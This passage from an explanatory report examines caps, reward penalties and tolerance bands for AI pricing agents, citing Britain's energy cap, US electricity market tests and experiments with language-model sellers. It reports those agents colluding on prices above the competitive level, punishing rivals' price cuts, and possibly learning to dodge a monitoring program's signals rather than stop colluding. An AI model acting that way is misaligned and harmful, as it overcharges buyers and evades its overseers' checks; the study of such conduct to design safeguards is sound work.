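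If the cap is below unit cost, the seller loses money on every sale. With a cap of 0.95 and a unit cost of 1, each firm loses about 2.5 per 100 potential buyers. A human manager would stop selling, but an agent that can only set a price charges the highest price allowed and keeps losing money. A designer who imposes a hard cap should give the agent a way to withdraw the product.

### Caps when demand is uncertain

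Many sellers have to order stock before they know how much they will sell. Earle, Schmedders and Tatur (2007) proved in *On Price Caps Under Uncertainty* that lowering a cap in this situation can reduce output, even when the cap is above cost. Their result is purely theoretical and concerns firms that choose how much to produce while the market sets the price.

When demand is known, a cap between cost and the monopoly price increases output. A monopolist normally holds back supply to keep the price high, but holding back is pointless once the cap stops the price from rising.

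When demand is uncertain, an extra unit may bring the firm a gain or a loss. If demand is strong, the unit sells at the cap and earns the difference between the cap and its cost. If demand is weak, the unit lowers the price of everything else the firm sells. Lowering the cap shrinks the gain in strong markets without reducing the loss in weak ones. It also makes the cap bind slightly more often, which encourages output, but this effect is too small to matter much when the cap is close to cost.

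Earle and colleagues give an example with one firm and a unit cost of 10. The market price is θ − Q, where Q is output and θ is a random number between 10 and 20, most likely near 15. The table shows the two cases from their example and three more that were calculated from the same profit equation.

| Cap | Output |
|---|---|
| None | 2.50 |
| 12 | 2.78 |
| 11 | 2.62 |
| 10.3 | 2.02 |
| 10.2 | 1.81 |

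If output stays at 2.02, lowering the cap from 10.3 to 10.2 reduces the expected profit on one more unit by 0.089, because a sale at the cap earns less. The cap also binds more often, but this adds back only 0.018, so the firm cuts production. A moderate cap of 12 increases output, but any cap below about 10.8 leaves output lower than it would be with no cap. As the cap approaches cost, output falls toward the amount that competitive firms would produce for the weakest possible demand, which is zero in this example.

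The result depends on the kind of uncertainty the firm faces. Earle and colleagues also describe a market with only two possible levels of demand, in which a lower cap still increases output. They argue that demand in real markets varies more smoothly. Letting firms throw away unsold stock does not change their conclusions.

For pricing agents, this danger is limited to products that the seller has to make or order in advance, and it is greatest when the cap is close to marginal cost. An accurate benchmark is normally some way above marginal cost because the competitive price includes a margin, but a benchmark that is too low could be close to it. Shortages can occur even without market power. Leautier (2018) notes in *On the long-term impact price caps* that a cap in a competitive industry leads to rationing.

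### Britain's household energy price cap

Since January 2019, Britain has capped household energy prices at the estimated cost of supply. People rather than learning agents set these prices, but the case shows what can happen when a hard cap falls behind costs.

The cap covers default tariffs, which apply to customers who have not chosen a deal. In 2016 the competition authority estimated that weak competition was costing households £1.4–2 billion a year, as Littlechild recalls in *The challenge of removing a mistaken price cap*. Littlechild, a former energy regulator, opposes the cap.

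Ofgem, the current regulator, adds up a notional supplier's costs and an allowance for profit. It limits the price per unit of energy, so a household that uses more still pays more. The amounts below are annual bills for a typical household, taken from *Explaining the July 2026 price cap* (2026) by Energy UK, the suppliers' trade association.

| Component | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
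|---|---|---|
| Wholesale energy | £652 | £837 |
| Networks | £463 | £463 |
| Operating costs | £274 | £292 |
| Policy costs | £106 | £105 |
| Other, including profit | £67 | £76 |
| Value added tax | £78 | £89 |
| Total | £1,641 | £1,862 |

At each update, Ofgem puts new data into fixed formulas without exercising judgement, as it explains in *Summary of changes to energy price cap 1 April to 30 June* (2026). Wholesale gas prices follow international markets, so a household supplier cannot inflate this part of the benchmark by raising its own tariffs. The original method's weakness was delay.

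Until 2022, Ofgem averaged wholesale prices over six months, waited about two months, and then fixed the cap for six months. The cap for October 2021 to March 2022 used prices only up to the end of July 2021. Wholesale gas prices rose nearly six-fold between February and December 2021. Increases after July could not affect the cap until April 2022, so by the end of March the newest price in the calculation was eight months old.

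Suppliers usually buy energy in advance for the default customers they expect, which partly protects them against rising prices. But the low cap also brought them customers they had not expected. Ofgem's *Price cap* (2022) describes how the capped tariff went from one of the most expensive on the market to the cheapest during the summer of 2021. Households whose fixed deals ended moved onto it and stayed, until about 24 million customers were on it. Suppliers had to buy the extra energy at current prices and sell it at the capped price. Ofgem estimated that this cost them up to £900 million that winter.

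The formula was also flawed because it used the price of energy for the next 12 months, although suppliers had to buy for the next six. When energy for the near future cost more than energy for later delivery, the cap was too low even if the price data were up to date. In the first three years, gains and losses from this mismatch roughly cancelled out. In the winter of 2021–22, the modelled loss reached £37 per customer, compared with no more than £20 in earlier winters.

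Between July 2021 and May 2022, 29 energy suppliers serving nearly four million households failed. The National Audit Office (2022) estimated in *The energy supplier market* that 28 of these failures cost about £2.7 billion, or £94 per customer, though it called the figure very uncertain. The largest part was the cost of buying energy for the failed suppliers' customers at prices above the cap. The remaining supplier, Bulb, was too large to handle in the same way, and the government spent another £0.9 billion running it in 2021–22.

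The National Audit Office concluded that many of the failed suppliers would probably have collapsed even without the cap, because Ofgem had licensed companies with weak finances. But it also found that Ofgem had not tested the cap's design in depth against large price shocks, and that the cap increased the costs passed on to customers when suppliers failed. The £900 million is therefore a better guide to the harm from the low benchmark than the full cost of the failures is.

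Before the crisis, large suppliers priced almost exactly at the cap. The first cap was £1,137, according to *More than half of energy customers on default tariffs*. Business Matters' *Big energy providers bunching prices just below price cap* reports that the default tariffs of the six largest suppliers averaged £1,133, with only £2 between the cheapest and the most expensive. Bulb's chief executive complained that the cap was meant to be "a maximum and not a target". The narrow range is not evidence of coordination, because suppliers that would each have charged more without a cap would also price at it. During the crisis, many fixed tariffs, which the cap does not cover, cost more than the capped tariff, and the Institute for Government says the cap acted for a time as a price floor.

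From October 2022, Ofgem updated the cap every three months and shortened the notice period to 30 working days. It estimated that quarterly updates would reduce the risk from unexpected changes in customer numbers by 74 percent. It also let suppliers recover losses from the 12-month formula once these exceeded £9 per customer. Energy UK's *The situation in the Gulf and impact on energy prices* (2026) describes the current method, in which Ofgem averages wholesale prices over the three months ending about one month before the new cap starts. When a cap expires, the newest price used to set it is about four months old, half as old as before.

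Ofgem has also revised other parts of the estimate, and its *Energy price cap operating cost and debt allowances decision* (2025) lowered the cap by an average of £8 per customer. The change in update frequency matters more, because it shifts part of the risk of a price shock from suppliers to households. After conflict in the Middle East pushed up gas prices, Ofgem announced a 26 percent increase in the cap for January to March 2027. Business Quarter's *Energy price cap rises by 26%* (2026) reports that this raises a typical household's annual bill from £1,723 to £2,166.

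## Linear and convex penalties in the agent's reward

An agent that learns well under a penalty stops raising its price when one more cent would add as much to the deduction as to profit. The price it settles on therefore depends on how steeply the deduction rises, so even a large deduction can leave the price unchanged.

### The price under a linear penalty

In the worked example, where profit is K − 5 × (p − 1.90)², the slope of the profit curve, or marginal profit, is

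marginal profit = 10 × (1.90 − p)

Suppose the benchmark is correct at 1.50. Above it, a linear penalty takes away λ per unit of price. The agent's reward peaks where marginal profit equals this amount, a requirement that economists call the first-order condition:

10 × (1.90 − p) = λ

Solving for the price gives

p = 1.90 − λ ÷ 10

A weight of 2 lowers the price from 1.90 to 1.70, halving the overcharge. At 1.70 the agent earns 0.20 less profit than at its preferred price and incurs a deduction of 0.40, so the rule lowers its reward by 0.60. Pricing at the benchmark would avoid the deduction but reduce profit by 0.80.

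A weight of 4 gives a price of exactly 1.50. Larger weights give the same price, because the deduction is zero at or below the benchmark and the formula does not apply below it. With a weight of 6, raising the price slightly above 1.50 adds 4 to profit per unit of price but 6 to the deduction. Lowering it slightly below 1.50 reduces profit by 4 per unit of price and leaves the deduction at zero, so the agent stays at 1.50.

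The marginal profit at 1.50 is 4, so any weight of at least 4 leads to the same price as a hard cap at 1.50. A weight of exactly 4 would still be unwise, because the agent's reward would be only 0.05 lower at 1.60 than at 1.50, and ordinary swings in profit could make such a small difference hard for the agent to learn from. With a weight of 8, the difference is 0.45.

### The price under a convex penalty

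If the penalty is λ times the squared excess, each extra unit of price adds 2λ × (p − 1.50) to the deduction. The first-order condition becomes

10 × (1.90 − p) = 2λ × (p − 1.50)

and the price is

p = 1.50 + 0.40 × 5 ÷ (5 + λ)

A weight of 15 gives 1.60. Raising the weight brings the price closer to 1.50, but each step closer takes a much larger increase.

| Penalty | Weight | Price | Deduction the agent pays |
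|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | 1.70 | 0.40 |
| Linear | 3 | 1.60 | 0.30 |
| Linear | 4 or more | 1.50 | 0 |
| Convex | 5 | 1.70 | 0.20 |
| Convex | 15 | 1.60 | 0.15 |
| Convex | 35 | 1.55 | 0.09 |
| Convex | 195 | 1.51 | 0.02 |

The price never quite reaches the benchmark, whatever the penalty's weight, because the squared penalty has zero slope there. At 1.50 the agent can still gain 4 per unit of price, and a tiny increase adds almost no penalty.

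This assumes that the agent can charge any price. Many agents instead choose from a list of prices, and a large enough weight then holds the price at the benchmark. If prices come in steps of 0.05, moving from 1.50 to 1.55 adds 0.1875 to profit, and a weight of 75 deducts the same amount. With one-cent steps, the weight has to be 395.

Agents that learn by trial and error from noisy profits should find the best price more reliably under the convex penalty than under the linear one. A linear weight of 3 and a convex weight of 15 both lead to a price of 1.60, but raising the price to 1.70 would lower the agent's reward by 0.05 under the linear penalty and by 0.20 under the convex one. The larger drop makes the best price easier to distinguish from nearby prices.

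### When a penalty is exact

In optimisation theory, a penalty is exact if some finite weight gives the same solution as a hard constraint. Take any problem of maximising f(x) while keeping g(x) at or below zero. The penalised version has no constraint and maximises

f(x) − λ × max(0, g(x))

Suppose f is concave (its slope never increases), g is convex, and g(x) < 0 for some x. Then the constrained solution also solves the penalised problem whenever λ is at least as large as the Lagrange multiplier, which is the rate at which the maximum of f rises as the constraint is loosened slightly. If λ is strictly larger than the multiplier, the penalised problem has no other solutions.

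For a price, g(p) is p − B, and the multiplier is the marginal profit at the benchmark. The proof takes two lines in this case. A concave profit curve never rises above its tangent at B, so

π(p) ≤ π(B) + (marginal profit at B) × (p − B)

The next step is to subtract the penalty λ × (p − B) from both sides. If λ is at least the marginal profit at B, the right-hand side is then at most π(B), so no price above the benchmark gives the agent a higher reward than the benchmark does. A squared penalty cannot ensure this at any weight, because its slope at B is zero and so cannot offset the marginal profit there.

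The result can fail if profit has more than one peak. Suppose a seller could earn 4 more at 2.30 than at the benchmark of 1.50 by serving only its most loyal customers, an average gain of 5 per unit of price. If marginal profit at 1.50 were 4, a linear penalty with a weight of 4.5 would stop small increases, but it would deduct only 3.60 at 2.30, so the agent would jump to that price. Adding the squared excess with a weight of 1 raises the deduction to 4.24, which makes the jump unprofitable. A designer who suspects a second peak could therefore combine the two shapes, using the linear part to hold the price at the benchmark and the convex part to deter large jumps.

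### The weight when two sellers face the penalty

The weight of 4 applies to the worked example, where the rival's behaviour is fixed. In the two-firm logit market, the necessary weight depends on how well the agents coordinate.

If both agents charge the competitive price of 1.473 and neither expects the other to follow a price rise, no penalty is needed, because a higher price would lower the profit of whoever charged it. If they raise their prices together, as a single owner would, each gains 42 per unit of price at 1.473, so the penalty weight has to be at least 42. If one agent's rival stays at 1.925, keeping that agent at 1.473 requires a weight of 45.

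These figures are for profit per 100 potential buyers. In a market of 1,000 buyers they would be ten times as large, so a weight that works for one product can be useless for another. The designer also rarely knows in advance how closely the agents will coordinate, which is one reason to adjust the weight during training.

### Fixed fines and damages

A fixed fine is the same at every price above the threshold, so an agent that pays it has no reason to charge less than its preferred price. In the worked example, lowering the price from 1.90 to the benchmark of 1.50 costs the agent 0.80 in profit. A fine below 0.80 leaves the price at 1.90 and a larger one brings it down to 1.50, so no fixed fine produces a price in between.

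*Optimal Cartel Pricing in the Presence of an Antitrust Authority* (Harrington, 2005) found that fines have even less influence on a cartel. In its theoretical model, firms that deliberately fix prices together raise them gradually to avoid suspicion, until they reach a steady level. A greater chance of detection lowers the steady price, and so does a higher damage multiple (how many times over the cartel must repay its overcharge). Fixed fines affect the path toward the steady price but not its level. Harrington notes in a companion paper that with fines alone, the steady price is the same as it would be without any antitrust law.

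The reason is how cartels get detected. In a related model, Harrington (2003) assumes that large price movements make buyers suspicious. Once the price has levelled off, a cartel charging a slightly higher price is no more likely to be caught, so its expected fine is the same. The fine makes the cartel less profitable but gives it no reason to charge less. Damages, however, grow with the overcharge, so every price increase raises the amount the cartel can expect to pay.

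The fine in the worked example can lower the price because the agent avoids it by pricing at 1.50, whereas Harrington's cartel risks detection for as long as it exists. A very large fine might still persuade firms not to form a cartel, but that decision is separate from what price to charge.

Damages behave much like a linear penalty. Suppose a rule charges each firm in the logit market a share m of its overcharge on every unit it sells:

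reward = (p − 1) × q − m × (p − B) × q

Here m is the product of the damage multiple and the chance of detection. For example, triple damages with a 30 percent chance of detection give an m of 0.9. If the two firms coordinate perfectly and B is correct, they charge 1.82 when m is 0.5 and 1.62 when it is 0.8. When m is about 0.89 or higher, they charge the competitive price of 1.473, so damages are an exact penalty in this market. The calculation treats the deduction as certain and leaves out the gradual price rises in Harrington's model.

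Harrington also found that the cartel charges more when the court calculates damages from a lower, more competitive benchmark, even though a lower benchmark increases the total bill. This is probably because damages depend on sales as well as on the overcharge per unit. A higher price loses some sales, and each lost sale saves the cartel more in damages when the benchmark is low. In the logit example with m at 0.5, lowering the benchmark from 1.473 to 1.30 raises the price from 1.82 to 1.85.

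Harrington assumed that cartel members would not cheat on each other. Calvano and colleagues' learning agents, however, kept prices high by retaliating against price cuts. A penalty might weaken that arrangement by making high prices less worth defending, an effect that Harrington's model cannot show.

### An accumulating penalty on language-model agents

Garra modelled the deduction for the DeepSeek-V3.1 agents on Harrington's damages. In each of the 300 periods, the rule first measures overpricing on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the joint-monopoly price:

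z = (average price of the two firms − 1.473) ÷ (1.925 − 1.473)

From period 25 onward, it turns this into a probability of detection:

φ = 0.02 + 0.8 × max(0, average z over 25 periods − 0.2) + 0.5 × (rise in z since the last period)

The probability cannot exceed 1, and a fall in z counts as zero. Because the average covers a long period, a brief price spike has little effect. The 0.2 is a tolerance band, below which steady prices carry only the background risk of 0.02.

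Each firm also builds up a stock of damages X. The harm it does in a period is its own overcharge times the quantity it sells, and

new X = 0.9 × old X + 0.15 × harm

reward = profit − φ × X

The rule subtracts the expected damages in every period rather than randomly determining whether an agent is caught, which removes one source of random variation from the experiment. The stock fades after an agent lowers its price, and about half is gone in seven periods.

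Suppose both agents hold the joint-monopoly price of 1.925. Each overcharges by 0.452 on 36.5 units, a harm of about 16.5 per period. The stock levels off at one and a half times this amount, or 24.7, and the detection probability levels off at 0.66. The deduction is therefore about 16.3, which leaves the agent with 17.4 of its 33.75 profit, less than the 22.3 it would earn at the competitive price.

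This penalty is convex because detection and damages both rise with the overcharge, and like the squared penalty, it is weak near the benchmark. At a steady price of 1.56, it deducts only about 0.12 from a profit of 25.8. The same formulas imply that two perfectly coordinated agents would do best at about 1.65, where each would keep about 26.9 after the deduction, so in theory the penalty is too weak to bring their price all the way down to 1.473.

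The agents came closer than that. Garra ran each condition seven times with both the profitability prompt and the undercutting prompt from Fish and colleagues. The collusion index in the table measures the average price over the last 50 periods on the same scale as z.

| Prompt | Condition | Price | Collusion index | Runs above 1.473 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profitability | No rule | 1.730 | 0.569 | 7 of 7 |
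| Profitability | Warning only | 1.582 | 0.242 | 6 of 7 |
| Profitability | Penalty | 1.508 | 0.080 | 3 of 7 |
| Undercutting | No rule | 1.398 | −0.166 | 2 of 7 |
| Undercutting | Warning only | 1.453 | −0.044 | 4 of 7 |
| Undercutting | Penalty | 1.432 | −0.091 | 2 of 7 |

With the profitability prompt, the penalty removed most of the overcharge, while the warning removed a little over half. With the undercutting prompt, the agents already charged less than the competitive price on average, so there was little overcharge for the penalty to reduce. Their average price still rose from 1.398 to 1.432. The penalty applies only above 1.473, so it is unlikely to have caused this rise, and differences of about 0.03 are probably chance. The 0.07 gap between the warning and the penalty under the profitability prompt is larger, but still too small to show which works better.

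Prices also varied around the average of 1.508. With the profitability prompt, the deduction came to 4.7 percent of profit over the last 50 periods, but it would have been about 0.2 percent if every run had held a steady price of 1.508. In some runs, prices must have stayed well above the competitive price or kept moving up and down, while in others they settled at or below it.

The agents knew their unit cost, price and sales, so they could have worked out that the reported profit was too low. Garra searched their written plans for words such as "penalty" and "fine" and found no clear sign that they had. Some plans under the profitability prompt mentioned stable coordination around $1.47. The agents apparently learned that this price was profitable but not why, as an ordinary reinforcement learner would.

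Garra also tried adding a third seller as a remedy, which drew its price at random from a narrow range around 1.473. This lowered the agents' prices more than the penalty did, to 1.325 with the profitability prompt. That is below the competitive price with the extra seller, which is about 1.389. A regulator would find this remedy harder to copy because it would require putting a real seller into the market.

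The experiment's main limit is that the rule used the exact competitive and joint-monopoly prices, which a regulator would have to estimate. Garra also chose the constants to give a penalty of reasonable size and tested no other values, so the experiment cannot show how much the result depends on them.

### Fines that do not follow a price formula

Two other experiments fined language-model agents without measuring how far their prices exceeded a benchmark. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, a 2026 position paper, copies of the small reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B set prices in the same logit market. Another copy, the Warden, received both firms' past prices and profits and set each firm's fine. It was told to bring about low prices in the long run while fining as little as possible. The instructions did not include the competitive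 price or a formula for the fines, so the Warden penalised whatever it judged to be collusive.

With two agents, the fines lowered the average price from 1.669 to 1.641 and the profit gain from 44 to 39 percent. With three agents, in a market adjusted to have similar reference prices, the profit gain rose from 15 to 31 percent. The experiment also included prompts that hinted at collusion or openly asked for it. Across all six combinations of prompt and number of agents, the profit gain fell in three and rose in three, as one would expect if the fines had no effect.

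The fines were probably too small to matter. They took between 3 and 5 percent of profit, while moving from the competitive to the joint-monopoly price raises profit by 51 percent. An agent also had no reliable way to learn which prices would lead to a smaller fine. Simply telling two agents that the government was monitoring their behaviour lowered the profit gain to 28 percent, but the results varied so much between runs that this may not have worked better than the fines.

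Public rules with much larger fines had a clearer effect. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) studied a Cournot market, in which firms choose how much to produce and total output determines the price. Two firms made the same two goods, and collusion meant dividing the market so that each firm dominated one good. The agents were GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, playing against copies of themselves or each other.

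The rules penalised signs of coordination in the firms' output. A program checked whether firms changed output in the same direction at once, whether their output stayed suspiciously similar, and whether any firm dominated a good or specialised in one. It did not compare prices with a benchmark, but Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used the known competitive and monopoly outcomes to set its thresholds. A first violation brought a warning. Repeated violations brought fines of 35, 75 and then 100 percent of the round's profit, with a minimum of $200, and finally suspension from the market. Firms could earn credits toward lower fines by returning to competitive behaviour.

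A fine of 35 percent of profit does not by itself change which output is most profitable, because it shrinks the profit from every choice in proportion. It deters collusion only if colluding makes the fine more likely. For that, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give the condition

chance of a sanction × cost of the sanction ≥ extra profit from colluding

If dividing the market adds 10 to a firm's profit and leads to a sanction half the time, the sanction has to cost the firm at least 20 to cancel the expected gain.

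Collusion was scored from 0 (none) to 4 (severe). Across 90 runs per condition, the average score fell from 3.10 without rules to 1.82 with them, and the share of severe cases fell from 50 to 5.6 percent. A written ban on collusion in the prompt only lowered the average score to 3.02. The rules lowered the score for all six combinations of models, so the effect does not depend on one particular model.

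The benefit to buyers is less certain. The score measures concentration and specialisation, which the program also penalised, so a lower score could partly reflect agents learning to avoid the program's signals. Total profit fell by 16 percent, but the fines themselves may account for some of that. The agents also read a notice in every round that described their status, the penalties and how to recover, and the experiment did not separate the effect of this information from that of the fines. Garra's experiment is better evidence that a deduction can work through the reward alone, because its agents received no such notice.

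### Penalising retaliation

A penalty can also target the retaliation that makes undercutting unprofitable, as Sivachandran and Paleja (2026) do in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*. Their method, CURB, compares the prices an agent charges after its rival has priced below the recent median with those it charges after the rival has priced above it, and penalizes the agent more the more they differ. For two agents, they prove that some finite weight on the penalty rules out any stable outcome that depends on retaliation, but both agents could still charge the monopoly price regardless of what the other does. In simulations with two Q-learning agents, the penalty alone reduced collusion only partly. The collusion index, measured here on profit, fell from 0.88 to almost zero once Sivachandran and Paleja also trained the agents on invented experiences in which a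 price cut went unpunished. The penalty uses no benchmark price, so a bad estimate of the competitive price cannot distort it. But calculating the profits in the invented experiences required the demand formula, and anyone who has that formula and the sellers' costs can compute the competitive price directly. The penalty may also discourage healthy competition, because an agent that lowers its price to keep up with a cheaper rival looks much like one that is retaliating.

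## Tolerance bands around the estimated price

A cap or penalty that starts exactly at the benchmark price B blocks or penalizes sellers for charging the competitive price whenever B is too low. If errors in both directions are equally common, this happens half the time. A tolerance band of width m makes it rarer by raising the threshold to B + m. But when the benchmark is correct, the band also lets an agent charge up to m above the competitive price without crossing the threshold.

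### Choosing the width

An honest seller crosses the threshold only when the benchmark is too low by more than the width of the band:

chance of a false alarm = chance that the benchmark error is below −m

Suppose the true competitive price is 1.50 and the estimation errors are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 0.10. This standard deviation is roughly the accuracy of the clustering method in the Iberian data, scaled to that price.

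| Width of band | Honest sellers above the threshold | Overcharge allowed when the benchmark is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.05 | 31% | 0.05 |
| 0.10 | 16% | 0.10 |
| 0.15 | 7% | 0.15 |
| 0.20 | 2.3% | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.6% | 0.25 |

Each 0.05 widening of the band allows another 0.05 of overcharge but prevents fewer false alarms than the one before. In a market with 100 honest sellers and 100 overcharging ones, widening the band from 0.10 to 0.15 prevents about nine false alarms and lets each overcharging seller charge 0.05 more, a total of 5.00 if each sells one unit. This is worthwhile if a false alarm does at least as much harm as an overcharge of about 0.54. For the step from 0.20 to 0.25, the figure is about 3.00, twice the competitive price. If honest sellers outnumber overcharging ones ten to one, that last figure falls to 0.30, so a wider band makes sense where overcharging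 is rare.

A designer who cannot quantify these harms can instead set the band using a tolerable rate of false alarms. A 5 percent rate requires a band 1.645 standard deviations wide, or 0.16 here. Under a hard cap with this band, an agent that prefers a price of 1.90 would charge 1.66 on average.

A poor benchmark makes this impossible. The New York method's average error, scaled in the same way, corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.43 if the errors are normal. Keeping false alarms at 5 percent would require a band of 0.71, which would put the average threshold at 2.21, well above the agent's preferred price. The cap would bind only when the benchmark was low, and it would remove about 0.06 of the 0.40 overcharge on average. Adelowo and Bohland similarly argue that better cost estimates in electricity allow stricter mitigation and also protect producers from unjustified intervention.

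Real errors are rarely this symmetrical. Much of the spread in the New York method's errors came from a few large overestimates, but only underestimates cause false alarms, so a band based on the standard deviation would probably be wider than necessary. It is safer to measure the errors on products with known costs, rank them, and choose m so that only 5 percent lie below −m.

A single band width may also not suit every seller. The ISO-NE External Market Monitor's *2025 Assessment of the ISO New England Electricity Markets* (2026), by the outside firm that reviews New England's power market, lists plants whose costs are especially hard to estimate. For a battery or a hydroelectric plant, the main cost of selling now is losing the chance to sell later at a better price, and this cost doesn't appear on a fuel bill. Such a seller needs a wider band than a plant with steady fuel costs.

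### What happens at the edge

The right width also depends on what happens when a seller's price crosses the threshold. A designer can forbid the higher price, deduct a penalty that rises from zero at the threshold, charge a fixed fine, or reset the price to the benchmark.

The table applies each rule with a band of 0.10. In the middle column, the benchmark is correctly set at 1.50, the threshold is 1.60 and the agent's preferred price is 1.90. In the last column, the benchmark is too low at 1.35, so the threshold is 1.45 and an honest seller that stays at 1.50 exceeds it by 0.05.

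| Rule at the edge | Price of the overcharging agent | Effect on the honest seller |
|---|---|---|
| Hard cap | 1.60 | has to charge 1.45 |
| Linear penalty, weight 4 | 1.60 | deduction of 0.20 |
| Squared penalty, weight 15 | 1.675 | deduction of 0.04 |
| Fixed fine of 0.80 | 1.60 | deduction of 0.80 |
| Reset to the benchmark | 1.60 | price drops to 1.35 |

The fine and the reset are equally severe for small and large excesses, so they need wider bands than the cap or the gradual penalties. An honest seller that knows the threshold can avoid both by charging 1.45, but it may not learn the threshold in time.

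Adding a band can raise the agent's price, but it can also leave the price unchanged or lower it. Under a linear penalty with a weight of 2, the agent charges 1.70 with or without a band of 0.10, because the penalty has the same slope at 1.70 in both cases. The band only halves the deduction, from 0.40 to 0.20. Under a fixed fine of 0.60, the band lowers the price. Without it, the agent keeps charging 1.90 and accepts the fine, because moving to 1.50 would reduce its profit by 0.80. With the band, the agent can avoid the fine by charging 1.60, which reduces its profit by only 0.45, so it lowers its price to 1.60.

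A reset penalizes the agent by setting its price below what it could have charged inside the band. After a reset to 1.50, the agent earns 0.35 less than at 1.60, so it stays at 1.60 if it expects a reset every time it goes higher. If the rule applies only some of the time, the agent weighs a guaranteed loss of 0.45 from staying at 1.60 against a possible loss of 0.80 from charging 1.90. It keeps charging 1.90 unless the chance of a reset is above about 56 percent.

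### The tests in US electricity markets

US electricity operators combine a band with a reset, and they intervene only after a seller has failed several tests. ISO New England, which runs the grid and the wholesale market in six northeastern states, begins with a structural test that asks whether the seller is in a position to raise prices. Outside areas cut off by transmission congestion, this means checking whether the seller is pivotal, so that the other sellers could not meet demand without it. Fusar Bassini and colleagues measure this with

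residual supply index = (total supply − the firm's supply) ÷ (demand + required reserves)

If the market has 20,000 megawatts available, the firm owns 2,500 of them and the system needs 18,000, the index is 0.97. A firm is pivotal when its index is below 1.

The conduct test then compares the seller's offer with the plant's reference level. The band above that level is $100 per MWh or 300 percent of the reference level, whichever is lower. A seller can offer up to $80 for a plant with a reference level of $20, and up to $140 for one with a reference level of $40. Offers below $25 are exempt.

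An offer that fails the conduct test still stands unless it also fails the impact test. To apply the impact test, the operator recalculates the market price with reference levels in place of the offers that failed the conduct test. An offer fails if it raised the price by more than $100 per MWh or 200 percent, whichever is lower.

The operator replaces an offer with the reference level only if the offer fails both the conduct test and the impact test. Suppose a pivotal seller has a plant with a reference level of $40 and offers its power at $160, which becomes the market price. The offer is $20 over the conduct threshold of $140. If the market price would have been $75 with the plant offered at its reference level, the impact is $85, which is within the impact threshold, and the offer stands. If the price would have been $55, the impact is $105, which exceeds the threshold, and the operator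 resets the offer to $40. An offer of $140 would have passed the conduct test in both cases.

The ISO-NE External Market Monitor (2020) explains that pairing the tests is meant to minimize intervention while holding sellers with market power to competitive conduct. The impact test gives honest sellers a second protection, because even if a reference level is much too low, the operator leaves the offer alone unless it has moved the market price a great deal.

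These bands are very wide. A 300 percent band on a competitive price of 1.50 would put the threshold at 6.00, and an agent with a preferred price of 1.90 would never reach it. Errors in the reference levels can hardly explain their width, since even the New York method's average error was far smaller. The bands are wide partly because regulators accept moderate markups as normal in real markets. But Fusar Bassini and colleagues note that the thresholds have not changed since the early 2000s and that nobody has validated them with data.

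ISO New England uses narrower bands where competition is weaker. In areas cut off by congestion, the conduct band is $25 or 50 percent. For plants that the operator orders to run at a certain level outside the normal auction, it is 10 percent.

NYISO has the same $100 or 300 percent band for uncongested areas. Its rule for congested areas applies when congestion adds more than $0.04 per MWh to the cost of supplying the area, and it makes the band narrower the more often this happens:

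band = 0.02 × average price over the past year × 8,760 ÷ congested hours in the year

Fusar Bassini and colleagues calculate the tolerance band for the area around Albany, which had 187 congested hours in 2018 and an average price of $37.98. The band is 2% of the average price, multiplied by the 8,760 hours in a year and divided by the number of congested hours, which gives $35.58. With 1,000 congested hours, it would have been $6.65.

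In effect, the formula limits how much sellers can overcharge over a year. If they added the full $35.58 to the price in all 187 hours, the average price over the year would rise by $0.76, or 2 percent. A designer of pricing agents could similarly give a narrow band to an agent that can often overcharge and a wider one to an agent that rarely can.

### Wide and narrow bands in practice

With the wide band, the operator almost never intervenes. ISO New England's *2025 Annual Markets Report* (2026) counts in asset hours (one generator running for one hour). From 2021 to 2025, pivotal sellers accounted for more than 60,000 asset hours a year. Over those five years, the operator replaced their offers under the general $100 or 300 percent rule in 206 asset hours, fewer than one in a thousand.

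In 2025 alone, the operator replaced offers in 210 of 1,106 asset hours, or 19 percent, under the 10 percent band for plants running on its orders. Besides the band's width, this case differs in that the plants face little competition and their offers can be replaced without failing an impact test.

A wide band does not prevent every false alarm. Of the 206 asset hours, 175 were in 2022, and some of those were mistakes. On December 24, 2022, the operator reset the offers of nine plants in one company's portfolio for several hours. The ISO-NE External Market Monitor judged this inappropriate and found that it had significantly affected the market. The monitor still recommends applying the tests hour by hour, so that the operator resets an offer only in the hours when that offer fails.

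New England's newer market for reserves shows what happens when a band is too narrow. Since March 2025, plants there have been able to sell a promise to be ready the next day. A plant receives a payment in advance, but must pay back the difference if the next day's energy price rises above a set level. The benchmark for its offer is mainly the average repayment the operator expects.

This expected cost is often $1 per MWh or less. Leaving aside any fuel costs, the conduct threshold is twice the expected cost or $2, whichever is higher, so an offer just above $2 can fail. Yet the actual cost is often more than $20. A cautious seller has good reason to ask for more than the expected cost, because it bears the risk that the actual cost will be much higher.

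The ISO-NE External Market Monitor found that the operator replaced offers far more often in this market than in the energy market. It often did so when demand was low or moderate, and the rule disproportionately affected small suppliers, even though they were unlikely to have market power. The rule based the band on the expected cost rather than on how much actual costs could differ from it, as it should have.

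The formula for the impact test added a flaw by making the limit dip as the expected cost rises from zero to $2. The limit is 1.5 times the typical gap between the conduct threshold and the benchmark. At an expected cost of zero, the gap is $2 and the limit is $3. At $1, the conduct threshold is still $2, so the gap shrinks to $1 and the limit to $1.50. At $2, the limit is back at $3. In July 2026 ISO New England (2026) asked the federal energy regulator to approve a minimum limit of $3, which would remove the dip.

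### Deterrence or a lax band

A low number of interventions is weak evidence of whether a tolerance band works. Suppose an agent's preferred price is 1.90 and any price above the threshold triggers a reset. With a threshold of 1.60, the agent charges 1.60 to avoid the reset. With a threshold of 2.00, it charges 1.90 and the rule has no effect. The operator records no violations in either case, although the price is 0.30 higher in the second. Competition could also have kept prices low without the rule.

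To tell these cases apart, Fusar Bassini and colleagues studied how sellers' offers change at the point where screening starts. They used 2019 offers from the real-time markets of New England and New York, where operators make final adjustments to supply. In New England, the conduct test applies only if the seller's residual supply index is below 1. A seller with an index of 0.99 has almost the same market power as one with an index of 1.01, but only the first faces the test. If the threat of a reset restrains sellers, their highest offers should drop suddenly at the cutoff. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity design. For New York, the researchers made the same comparison at the level of congestion where screening starts.

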